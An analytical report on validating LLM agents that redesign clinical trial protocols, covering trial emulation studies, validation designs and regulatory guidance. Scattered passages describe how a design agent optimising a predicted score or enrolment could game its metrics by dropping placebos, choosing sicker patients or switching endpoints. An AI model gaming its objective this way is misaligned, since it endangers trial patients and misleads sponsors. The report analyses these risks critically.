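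Patients at low and medium risk survived about as long as trial participants and gained about as much from treatment. Those at high risk died sooner and gained less. These results are compatible with Liu and colleagues' findings, because an average can stay the same or improve while one group does badly. But they mean the type of criterion matters. Dropping a laboratory test that has little to do with prognosis may do no harm, while admitting many very ill patients could shrink the measured benefit and expose those patients to side effects for little gain.

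### EmulatRx: five agents and a patient database

EmulatRx uses LLM agents for much of this work. Weill Cornell Medicine's *AI Research Team Could Streamline Clinical Trial Design* describes the system, which Fei Wang's team published in *Nature Communications* in July 2026. A Trialist agent reads past studies and outlines a protocol. An Informatician turns the protocol into database queries that find suitable patients. A Clinician checks the medicine against published research, a Statistician estimates the treatment's effect, and a Supervisor coordinates them. A human expert can pause the process and correct it.

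*TrialGenie* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, appears to describe an earlier version with the same five agents. The Statistician could run Trial Pathfinder's calculation and pass the results to the Clinician or Supervisor, which decided whether to keep, change or remove each criterion. As in ClinicalReTrial, a language model proposed the changes, but here the evidence for them came from patient data.

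That evidence depends on the agents selecting the right patients. Li and colleagues tested four language models on queries for five trials, and the best, GPT-4o, made 12 errors. In four of these errors, it linked a criterion to the wrong medical concept in the database. Such a mistake can change which patients enter the emulated trial without stopping the query from running. Newer models would probably make fewer such errors.

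They wouldn't necessarily fix the statistics. Li and colleagues also gave the Statistician simulated patients for whom they knew the true effect.

| True hazard ratio | Estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 (0.54 to 0.74) |
| 1 | 1.04 (0.90 to 1.20) |
| 2 | 1.75 (1.52 to 2.03) |
| 3 | 2.81 (2.43 to 3.24) |

The agent got the direction of the effect right every time but understated the strongest benefit. It estimated a 10-percentage-point reduction in risk when the true figure was 17.6, which lies outside the interval for the estimate. Li and colleagues still conclude that the agent reliably recovers the truth. All four language models gave identical estimates because they chose the same matching method, so a more capable model that made the same choice would have given the same estimate.

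Three case studies used records from intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV, a public hospital database. The results were mixed:

- For nesiritide in acute heart failure, the main analysis gave a hazard ratio of 0.73, a significant benefit. Li and colleagues call this consistent with existing evidence. But the trial they emulated, ASCEND-HF, found no significant effect on deaths within 30 days. Their second method gave about 0.98 at 30 days, much closer to the trial.
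- For dialysis and similar treatments in severe kidney injury, the agents found no significant effect on deaths within 90 days.
- For hydrocortisone in septic shock, the estimate leaned towards harm (1.20), which did not match the original trial. Doctors may give steroids to the patients who are doing worst, in ways that the records only partly capture.

The agents could also base a new eligibility criterion on a chance result. When the Statistician finds no significant effect overall, it can prompt the Clinician for ways to split the patients and then test each group. In the kidney study, the agents split patients by sex, age, lactate and sodium, which created eight groups. If the treatment did nothing and the eight tests were independent, there would be a 34% chance of at least one significant result. The real tests overlap, so the chance is somewhat lower. In this study, none of the groups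 showed a significant effect, and the Clinician recommended further research.

The published system, EmulatRx, went further than the earlier version. Weill Cornell Medicine reports that it was tested on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease as well as acute conditions, and that it reproduced many known treatment effects. Nobody has yet run a trial using a protocol that EmulatRx produced, according to Saram Consulting's *Five Agents, One Protocol, Zero Prospective Validation* (2026). The team wants broader validation in other health systems before deployment, and Wang told the university, "We still need randomized controlled trials."

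### How often emulations agree with trials

RCT-DUPLICATE, the project behind the liraglutide example, is the best-known test of whether emulations can be trusted. Wang and Schneeweiss led a team that emulated 32 drug trials using three US insurance databases. They chose trials that looked feasible to emulate because the treatments and outcomes appear in insurance claims and the databases had enough patients to match each trial's statistical power. For each trial, they registered a protocol before comparing outcomes between the treatment groups, which they balanced on more than 100 characteristics.

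They measured agreement in several ways. Correlation shows whether drugs that looked better in the trials also looked better in the emulations. The other measures count how often the two studies agreed on statistical significance, how often the emulated estimate fell inside the trial's 95% interval, and how often the gap between the two was small enough to be chance. For the last of these, they calculated

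z = (θ_trial − θ_emulation) / √(σ²_trial + σ²_emulation)

where each θ is an estimated effect (usually the logarithm of a hazard ratio) and each σ² its variance. A pair agreed if z was between −1.96 and 1.96.

| Measure | All 32 trials | 16 closer emulations | 16 looser emulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Agreed on significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate inside the trial's interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
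| Gap compatible with chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

The closer emulations produced good results, but the team divided the trials into closer and looser ones after seeing how the project had gone. The measures also have weaknesses. For example, a very imprecise estimate easily passes the last test because a large σ² makes z small.

Some failures were serious. In IMPACT, a trial in chronic lung disease, the drug combination reduced flare-ups, with a ratio of 0.85. The emulation gave a ratio of 1.13, with an interval entirely above 1, so a sponsor relying on it would have concluded that the treatment made patients worse.

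Heyard and colleagues, in *Design differences explain variation in results between randomized trials*, looked for the causes of such gaps. Wang, Tang and colleagues report that the analysis covered 29 of the trials and that three features explained much of the variation. First, some treatments began in hospital, where insurance claims don't record individual drugs. Second, some trials took patients off an existing medicine when the study began, so their results combined the effects of starting one drug and stopping another. Third, some drugs took a long time to work, and patients in ordinary care often stop taking a drug sooner than trial participants do.

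The first of these may not apply to EmulatRx, because hospital records list the drugs that patients receive in hospital. The other two depend on what patients have to do in the trial, and better software for reading records can't supply data on things that rarely happen in ordinary care.

Wang, Tang and colleagues then widened the comparison to 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies. The correlation between emulation and trial results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 closer emulations. On average, the emulations neither overstated nor understated treatment effects, but 41% of their estimates differed from the trial's by 20% or more. For a trial with a hazard ratio of 0.80, a 20% difference is 0.16, about three times the average improvement from Trial Pathfinder's looser criteria.

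Differences between the patients may explain some of the disagreement. In two studies that used records from US veterans, 98.8% of the emulated patients were men, compared with 66% in the trial, and the results disagreed. The treatment may work differently in women, which a sponsor changing eligibility criteria would want to know, but the disagreement could equally reflect other ways in which veterans or their records differ.

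### CAROLINA, predicted before the trial reported

For each of two trials in RCT-DUPLICATE, the team registered its protocol and produced its estimate before the trial's results were public, so those results couldn't influence the analysis.

One was CAROLINA, which compared linagliptin with glimepiride in people with type 2 diabetes to see whether either led to more heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. The emulation predicted no significant difference, with a hazard ratio of 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.05). The trial also found none, with a hazard ratio of 0.98 (0.84 to 1.14).

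This forecast of a large trial was correct, but it is less impressive alongside the project's emulations of three other trials of drugs in linagliptin's class.

| Trial | Comparator in the trial | Trial's hazard ratio | Emulated hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAVOR-TIMI | Placebo | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| TECOS | Placebo | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| CARMELINA | Placebo | 1.02 | 0.90 |
| CAROLINA | Glimepiride | 0.98 | 0.91 |

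All four emulations made the drug look better for the heart than it was. In the emulations of the three placebo trials, the interval lay entirely below 1, suggesting a benefit that did not appear in the trials. Patients in ordinary care aren't given placebos, so researchers have to use patients on another treatment as the comparison group. CAROLINA compared two drugs that doctors choose between in practice, which probably helped its emulation.

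The second advance prediction was for PRONOUNCE, which compared the cardiovascular effects of two prostate cancer drugs. The emulated hazard ratio was 1.35 and the trial's was 1.28, but the trial's confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79, so almost any forecast would have agreed with the result.

Two predictions are too few to establish a success rate, and older evidence is discouraging. Wang, Tang and colleagues cite a study by Hemkens and colleagues of 16 comparisons in which researchers published an analysis of routine health data before anyone ran the trial. Those analyses tended to markedly overestimate the treatments' effects on mortality. Many probably lacked the safeguards of a modern emulation, such as a clearly defined starting day.

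### From one trial's effect to the effect of an edit

RCT-DUPLICATE emulated each trial with criteria as close as possible to the trial's own. Redesigning a trial requires predicting how its result would change under different criteria, and high agreement across 32 different trials doesn't guarantee that emulation can predict this well. The correlation of 0.82 reflects differences between drugs, much as a predictor's AUC reflects differences between trials.

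Comparing treatment effects under two sets of criteria is in one respect easier than estimating either effect, because some errors cancel. Suppose the true hazard ratio is 0.80 under both strict and loose criteria, and the emulation makes every estimate 10% too low. Both estimates will be 0.72, correctly showing that loosening the criteria doesn't change the hazard ratio.

The errors won't cancel if doctors choose treatments differently for the patients whom the looser criteria admit. Among people with poor kidney function, for example, they might give a new drug only to the fittest. The emulation's estimate might then be 10% too low under the strict criteria and 15% too low under the looser ones, giving 0.72 and 0.68. A sponsor would see an improvement of 0.04, nearly as large as Trial Pathfinder's average, although the drug works equally well in both groups.

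To find out how often this happens, researchers would need trials of the same drug with different entry rules. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) makes the general point that RCT-DUPLICATE could check its emulations against real trials, and treats emulated results as hypotheses to be confirmed where no trial exists. A new redesign has not yet been tried, so its emulated results would also be hypotheses.

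### Pragmatica-Lung: a real trial with few entry rules

Sponsors can also test looser eligibility criteria by running a trial with them. SWOG, a US network that runs cancer trials, opened Pragmatica-Lung (S2302) in March 2023. Human researchers designed it without an LLM redesign agent. It compared a combination of ramucirumab and pembrolizumab with standard treatment in people whose advanced non-small cell lung cancer had progressed after immunotherapy. The protocol had few eligibility criteria, and hospitals had to report little beyond survival and serious unexpected side effects.

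The trial enrolled quickly, reaching more than 800 participants by December 2024, or nearly 40 a month. This fits the idea that simpler criteria help recruitment, but other things also made the trial easy to join and run. The light paperwork may have persuaded more hospitals to take part, both drugs were already on the market, and SWOG had a national network of sites. No parallel version of the trial used strict criteria with everything else the same, so we can't tell how much the simpler criteria sped up enrollment.

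People on the combination in Pragmatica-Lung did not live significantly longer than those on standard treatment, and the hazard ratio was close to 1. An earlier phase 2 trial of the same combination, with 136 participants, had found a hazard ratio of 0.69. If that had been the true effect in Pragmatica-Lung's patients, about 230 deaths would have given an 80% chance of detecting it, and a trial of more than 800 people with advanced lung cancer should produce far more deaths.

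The looser criteria may explain the disappointing result if they admitted people who were too ill to benefit. Alternatively, the phase 2 result may have been too optimistic, because it came from a small trial and sponsors tend to take forward the drugs whose early results look best. In that case, a trial with strict criteria would have been just as disappointing and taken longer. Comparing participants who would have met the phase 2 criteria with those who would not could help separate these explanations, though each group would be smaller and its estimate less precise.

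The trial finished but missed its primary endpoint, so it would count as a success for a model trained to predict completion and as a failure under HINT's definition. Either way, it quickly and clearly showed patients and doctors that the combination doesn't prolong survival.

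## How a redesign tool could be validated before use

A redesign agent is hard to test because each trial runs under only one protocol, and Pragmatica-Lung's simple entry rules are hard to test for the same reason. The most reliable test is a randomised comparison across many trials, but that would be slow and expensive. Cheaper tests can come first to rule out tools that aren't worth testing this way.

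### Scoring changes that sponsors have already made

The cheapest test uses past redesigns. Researchers would list every case in which a sponsor ran a second trial of the same drug for the same disease, including those that failed again, and have the predictor score the first and second protocols. If the predicted gain, Δp, is informative, it should be larger on average for the reruns that succeeded than for those that didn't.

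A simpler version counts how often the predictor gives the successful trial in a pair the higher score, as suggested for Xing and colleagues' eight pairs. It needs pairs in which exactly one trial succeeded, including some in which the drug succeeded first and failed later. With about 194 pairs, the test would have an 80% chance of distinguishing a predictor that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses. Researchers would also have to keep both trials in each pair out of the predictor's training data.

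Amendments, which change a protocol while a trial is running, offer more cases and hold the drug and sponsor constant. Old versions of the registry records show when a sponsor loosened a criterion, but the sponsor would have to supply the monthly enrolment figures. Enrolment often recovers by itself after a bad month, which can make an amendment look more effective than it was. For example, a trial that averages ten patients a month might enrol only five, leading the sponsor to amend the criteria. If enrolment returns to ten the next month, the amendment will seem to have doubled it, even if it did nothing. Comparing the trial with others that had an equally bad month but made no amendment would remove much of this error.

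Patient-level data from finished trials allow a better test of edits that narrow eligibility. Aggarwal and Bhatt (2026), in *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials*, describe a simulation by Oikonomou and colleagues that used data from two such trials, SPRINT and IRIS. An algorithm learned which participants were likely to benefit and gave them a higher chance of entering the simulated trial. The simulated trials needed 14% to 18% fewer participants and gave similar estimates of the treatment effect. The original investigators had assigned treatments at random, so this method avoids the main weakness of trial emulation. But it can't test looser criteria, because the finished trials contain no data on people who were turned away.

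A predictor that fails these tests isn't worth testing further. Passing shows that the predictor works on changes that human experts thought sensible, but an agent that searches for high scores may propose changes of a different kind.

### Predictions about trials that have not started

CT Open and similar platforms already show how to lock a forecast before the results exist. For a redesign tool, the locked file should also contain the proposed edits and the agent's reasons for them, written so that the sponsor's original trial can test them.

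For example, if an agent claims that a waiting rule is keeping patients out, it should forecast what share of the people screened will be turned away by that rule. The sponsor can often check this forecast without running the redesign, because many trials log who was screened and why they didn't join. If the agent forecasts 30% and the log shows 2%, its diagnosis was wrong. If the log also shows 30%, the rule was an obstacle, though some of those people might have declined to join anyway.

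This test would also check whether the tool can work out what, if anything, is likely to go wrong in a trial that hasn't started. ClinicalReTrial skips this step because its agent starts with a known failure mode. The test should include trials with good prospects, to see whether the tool leaves them alone.

### Blinded review by experts

Experts can look for dangerous edits before any patient is exposed to them. They would compare the original protocol with the agent's version, both in the same format, without knowing which is which. Including a third version edited by a human team would show whether the agent adds anything to ordinary editing.

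The organisers should also plant some edits they know are dangerous, such as the one that admitted newborns on QT-prolonging drugs to the stannsoporfin trial. Suppose the reviewers catch eight of ten planted edits and find four dangerous ones among the agent's own. If they catch the agent's dangerous edits at the same rate as the planted ones, the agent probably made about five.

If reviewers find no dangerous edits in 100 redesigns, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 redesigns with no dangerous edits. Experts' forecasts of whether a redesign will succeed deserve less trust, because the investigators Benjamin and colleagues surveyed were overoptimistic.

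### Randomising the agent's suggestions

To find out whether an agent's suggestions change results, researchers could recruit teams that are about to start trials and randomly assign half to receive the suggestions and half to plan as usual. Teams could reject any suggestion, but the analysis should keep every trial in its assigned group. Otherwise, if teams with more money or experience tend to accept advice, their advantages could be mistaken for an effect of the suggestions.

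The researchers would also need a measure of success that doesn't reward false positives. A good measure is whether the trial enrolled enough patients to answer its question and gave a clear answer, positive or negative. If independent judges set the question beforehand, an agent would not score better on this measure by switching to an easy endpoint.

A Study Within A Trial (SWAT) is a smaller option. It tests a way of running trials inside a larger trial, for instance by randomly sending people one of two invitation letters. Treweek and colleagues pooled many such experiments in a 2018 Cochrane review, *Strategies to improve recruitment to randomised trials*. In some, researchers randomly invited people either to an open trial, in which participants know which treatment they are getting, or to a blinded one with a placebo. The open design recruited about 10 percentage points more of the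 people invited (95% interval 7 to 13).

This is strong evidence that a protocol change can improve recruitment, and it also shows that an agent rewarded only for enrolment might drop the placebo. The trial would then fill faster but provide weaker evidence that the drug works, because participants who know they are taking it may report feeling better for that reason alone.

SWATs need far fewer trials because they compare people rather than whole trials. Detecting a rise from 65% to 75% in the share of invited people who join takes about 326 invited people per group, which one large trial can supply. SWATs work best for testing features that can safely differ between participants or hospitals, such as letters, reminders and visit times.

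Sponsors could also randomise an eligibility rule by hospital. Half the hospitals might enrol people with reduced kidney function while the others exclude them. The treatment comparison would remain fair because each hospital would assign its own patients to the drug or the comparator at random. But the sponsor would need approval for both versions and some evidence that the looser one is safe. Endpoints don't need randomising, since investigators can often measure both versions in every participant. The dexmedetomidine trial, for example, could have reported pain over 24 hours as well as 48.

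### Why success takes so many trials to measure

Xing and colleagues' redesigns raised the average predicted probability of success from 0.705 to 0.779. Suppose those were the real success rates without and with the tool. The number of trials needed in each group is about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This gives

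n = 7.85 × (0.208 + 0.172) / 0.074² ≈ 545

The study would need about 1,090 trials in total, more than four times the 254 lung cancer trials that finished in 2025. If the real gain were smaller, it would need even more.

| Success rate without the tool | Success rate with it | Trials per group |
|---|---|---|
| 70.5% | 77.9% | 545 |
| 70.5% | 74.2% | 2,290 |
| 45% | 47% | 9,700 |

The second row assumes that half the predicted gain is real. The last row may be more accurate for safety failures, because a 7-point rise in ClinicalReTrial's safety score raises a typical trial's overall chance of success by only about 2 points.

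Phase 3 trials also last one to four years. Developers could replace the tool's language model many times in that period, so the tested version would be out of date before the results were in. Sponsors would therefore learn more from the study about whether this kind of redesign works than about the version on sale.

### Measures that need fewer trials

Enrolment is easier to study because it varies continuously and shows results within months. If δ is the change in the logarithm of the enrolment rate and σ is how much that logarithm varies among similar trials, the number needed in each group is

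n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² · σ² / δ²

With an invented σ of 0.8, about 61 trials per group would be enough to detect a 50% rise in the enrolment rate. Faster enrolment is valuable, but it doesn't show that the new patients can benefit from the drug or take it safely.

Event rates are another practical measure. Suppose a protocol assumes that 10% of patients on placebo will have a heart attack within a year. After following 1,000 placebo patients for a year, investigators will know the true rate to within about 2 percentage points, so they can detect a bad forecast from one large trial. The forecast matters because, as in the asthma example, a trial with fewer events is less likely to produce a significant result. But an agent can raise the event rate by choosing sicker patients, who may benefit less from the treatment.

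Companies often count protocol amendments, because each one takes time and money. *Companies Applying AI to De-Risk Clinical Trials* (Rohozianska, 2026) reports that the data company ConcertAI claims roughly 50% fewer substantial amendments when sponsors first test their designs on its data, and that TriNetX claims a reduction of more than 20%. The ConcertAI figure comes from internal benchmarks, and Rohozianska doesn't mention a randomised comparison for either company. Sponsors who buy such services may plan more carefully anyway. Fewer amendments also aren't always better. Some protect patients when new safety information arrives, and a team can keep its count low by leaving a bad rule in place.

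### VITAL: checks on how an agent behaves

*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, November 2026) argues that testers should examine the steps an agent takes as well as its final answer, because an agent can produce a plausible protocol after retrieving the wrong study or losing information between steps. The framework comes from a team at AstraZeneca, NVIDIA, the research contractor IQVIA and the University of California, Irvine.

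They first calculate a risk score:

R = A × M_reversibility × M_transparency × M_patient

A runs from 1, for an agent that only retrieves text, to 10, for one that changes its own behaviour over time. The multipliers rise when an action is hard to undo, hard to explain or likely to affect patients. Support for trial design has an A of 9 because it balances competing goals, and each multiplier is 1.5, so it scores 30.4. This score is in the "Very High" category, above the three other uses that Burugupalli and colleagues scored. Choosing hospitals for a trial scores 6.9.

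The numbers are illustrative. With a milder set of multipliers, the design score falls to 17.6 and the category to "High". Nobody has yet shown that different assessors would give the same tool the same score.

VITAL requires people to approve a design agent's assumptions, the weight it gives each goal, the scenarios it considers and the final design. ClinicalReTrial can run five rounds of editing, searching for the highest score on one failure mode, before anyone looks at the result. Under VITAL, someone would first have to decide how to weigh a better enrolment score against more risk to patients.

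The sponsor must also arrange independent clinical and statistical review and keep a full log of the agent's steps. Testers check the agent's calculations, run the agent repeatedly to see whether its recommendations are stable, and change its assumptions to see whether the design it recommends changes too. They look for designs that break a stated limit, and for "dominated" designs, which are worse than another design on at least one goal and better on none. They also check that the agent doesn't present one design as the best when the ranking depends on value judgements.

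These checks could catch many faults, but none compares the agent's designs with the results of real trials. A design agent could pass them by giving stable, well-documented advice that has no effect on whether trials succeed. This gap is surprising because Burugupalli and colleagues do ask for such evidence from agents that forecast enrolment, which have to pass tests on past data and show that their forecasts are calibrated.

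### What US and European regulators cover

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Its seven steps start with defining the question and the model's exact role, and end with judging whether the model is good enough for that role. A company should provide more evidence for a model that carries more risk.

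The draft's scope section doesn't mention tools that write protocols, and whether the draft covers them is open to argument. It excludes drug discovery. It also excludes uses that only make work more efficient, such as drafting a regulatory submission, provided that they don't affect patient safety or the reliability of a study's results. That second exemption shouldn't apply to an agent that drops a safety exclusion or changes an endpoint, because it affects both safety and reliability, though a sponsor could argue that the agent merely helps with drafting. FDA also counts a company's application to begin testing a new drug in people, which includes the protocol, as part of regulatory decision-making.

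The case for coverage is strongest when a sponsor cites the tool's output to the regulator, for example by using predicted side effects to justify a higher dose. It is weaker when the sponsor adopts the tool's edit as its own and defends it on ordinary medical grounds. The FDA encourages companies that are unsure to ask early.

The guidance is not binding and still appears to be a draft. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* called it a draft in May 2026, as did a software vendor's guide, IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), in October. Leadership changes at the agency make it hard to predict when a final version will come out. Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) reported in July that Commissioner Marty Makary and the chief AI officer had left. Makary's acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, is also leaving, according to RAPS's *This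 Week at FDA*, a newsletter for regulatory specialists.

In January 2026, FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) jointly published ten principles for AI in drug development. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) covers AI that companies use to generate or analyse evidence, and asks for validation in proportion to the risk. It doesn't name protocol design, though someone could read "generate evidence" to include designing the trial that produces it. The principles are voluntary, and FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* says developers "can consider" them. The EU's AI Act probably adds little, since Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026) advises that the Act's high-risk rules won't apply to most uses of AI in developing medicines.

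A planned American pilot comes closer to trial design. In April, FDA (2026) asked for comments on using AI in early-phase trials. Possible uses in its notice include choosing patients by biomarker, validating endpoints and supporting adaptive designs, which change as results come in. The agency plans to apply the considerations in its draft guidance. Companies and academics asked it to set specific metrics and goals, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*. If those metrics included a comparison with similar trials that don't use AI, the pilot could provide some of the missing evidence.

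### Trials that AI has already influenced

The clearest example of AI shaping a late-stage protocol is a planned phase 3 trial of AAV-GAD, MeiraGTx's gene therapy for Parkinson's disease. It delivers the gene for an enzyme that makes GABA, a chemical messenger involved in movement. MeiraGTx has formed a joint venture with Hologen, a London company that trains models on patient records and brain scans. According to Rohozianska, Hologen is using these models to analyse earlier trials and refine the phase 3 design.

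MeiraGTx's chief executive, Alexandria Forbes, claims that this work has already made the trial less risky. Her reason, according to Fierce Biotech's *Hologen AI commits up to $430M*, is that the AI identified changes in the brains of 14 patients in an earlier trial that suggest the therapy alters the course of the disease. Such a finding could help the company choose patients or endpoints. But with only 14 patients, a correlation must be at least 0.53 to reach statistical significance, so a significant correlation is likely to be larger than the true one.

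The phase 3 trial has no result yet. Pharmaceutical Technology reported that it would start in mid-2025, but MeiraGTx later announced that it still expected to begin "in the coming months". Even a success would provide little evidence about ClinicalReTrial's approach, because Hologen's system analyzes patient data and is not an LLM agent that edits text to raise a predicted score. There is also no plan to run the trial under the design that MeiraGTx would otherwise have used.

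In 2025, Owkin, a French-American company, gave its cancer drug OKN4395 to the first patient in a phase 1 trial that it calls "AI-optimized". Its software helped choose which cancers to include and used biomarkers to define patient subgroups. Rohozianska reports no results from the trial. A phase 1 trial mainly tests safety and dose, so it couldn't show that those choices made the drug more likely to work.

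QuantHealth says it has simulated more than 350 trials on virtual patients, with an accuracy of up to about 90%. This figure is hard to interpret because it is a maximum and is given without a base rate. The company also compares thousands of versions of a protocol to find the best, but accuracy on protocols that sponsors chose doesn't show that the winning version would do better in a real trial.

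### Should sponsors have to validate these tools?

Nobody asks experienced trial designers to show in a randomised study that their edits raise success rates, even though many human-written protocols are bad, judging by how many trials fail to recruit enough patients. An ethics committee already has to approve every protocol before anyone joins the trial, whoever wrote it. If the committee can recognise a dangerous exclusion rule written by a doctor, it can also do so when a language model wrote the rule.

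Delaying a tool also has drawbacks. Duke Clinical Research Institute's *AI in Clinical Development*, a summary of a January 2026 meeting, warns that organisations test low-risk tools too heavily and leave them stuck in pilot projects. It lists AI that assesses whether a protocol is feasible as low-risk, whereas VITAL rates design support "Very High", probably because the two are describing different jobs. A tool that warns of slow enrolment leaves the decision to the team, while a redesign agent may rewrite the endpoint. The Duke summary also puts anything that directly affects how a trial determines its endpoints in the highest tier.

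Some tools are also much easier to check than a redesign tool. Aggarwal and Bhatt describe RECTIFIER, a language-model system that reads medical notes to find eligible patients. It was 97.9% to 100% accurate across 13 criteria, compared with 91.7% to 100% for study staff. Each patient either meets a criterion or doesn't, so RECTIFIER's output can be compared with a correct answer, which isn't possible for a redesign.

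The best argument for holding a tool to a higher standard than a person is that one tool may edit hundreds of protocols. If 200 human teams each have an independent 5% chance of making a particular dangerous mistake, about ten trials will be affected, and almost never more than about 20. If all 200 teams instead use one tool, with a 5% chance of a flaw that puts the same mistake in every protocol, the average is still ten, but there is a 5% chance that all 200 trials are affected.

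Ethics committees are poorly placed to catch this because they review one protocol at a time. Dropping an exclusion for heart disease may look reasonable in each trial and seem suspicious only once someone notices that the tool does it in every trial. The committee may not know that an earlier draft had the exclusion. Burugupalli and colleagues point out that human reviewers are a safeguard only if they have enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm.

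The evidence required before a sponsor adopts an edit should therefore depend on the edit. A sponsor shouldn't need evidence from 1,090 trials to delete a pointless waiting period, especially if it can see from its own screening log that the requirement keeps people out. Loosening a safety exclusion or replacing a primary endpoint should require much more, including independent review by people who can see the original text and the agent's reasons. Because no single committee can see the patterns in a tool's edits across trials, the developer should record every edit that sponsors adopt and what happened in the trial, and let outside researchers examine the record.
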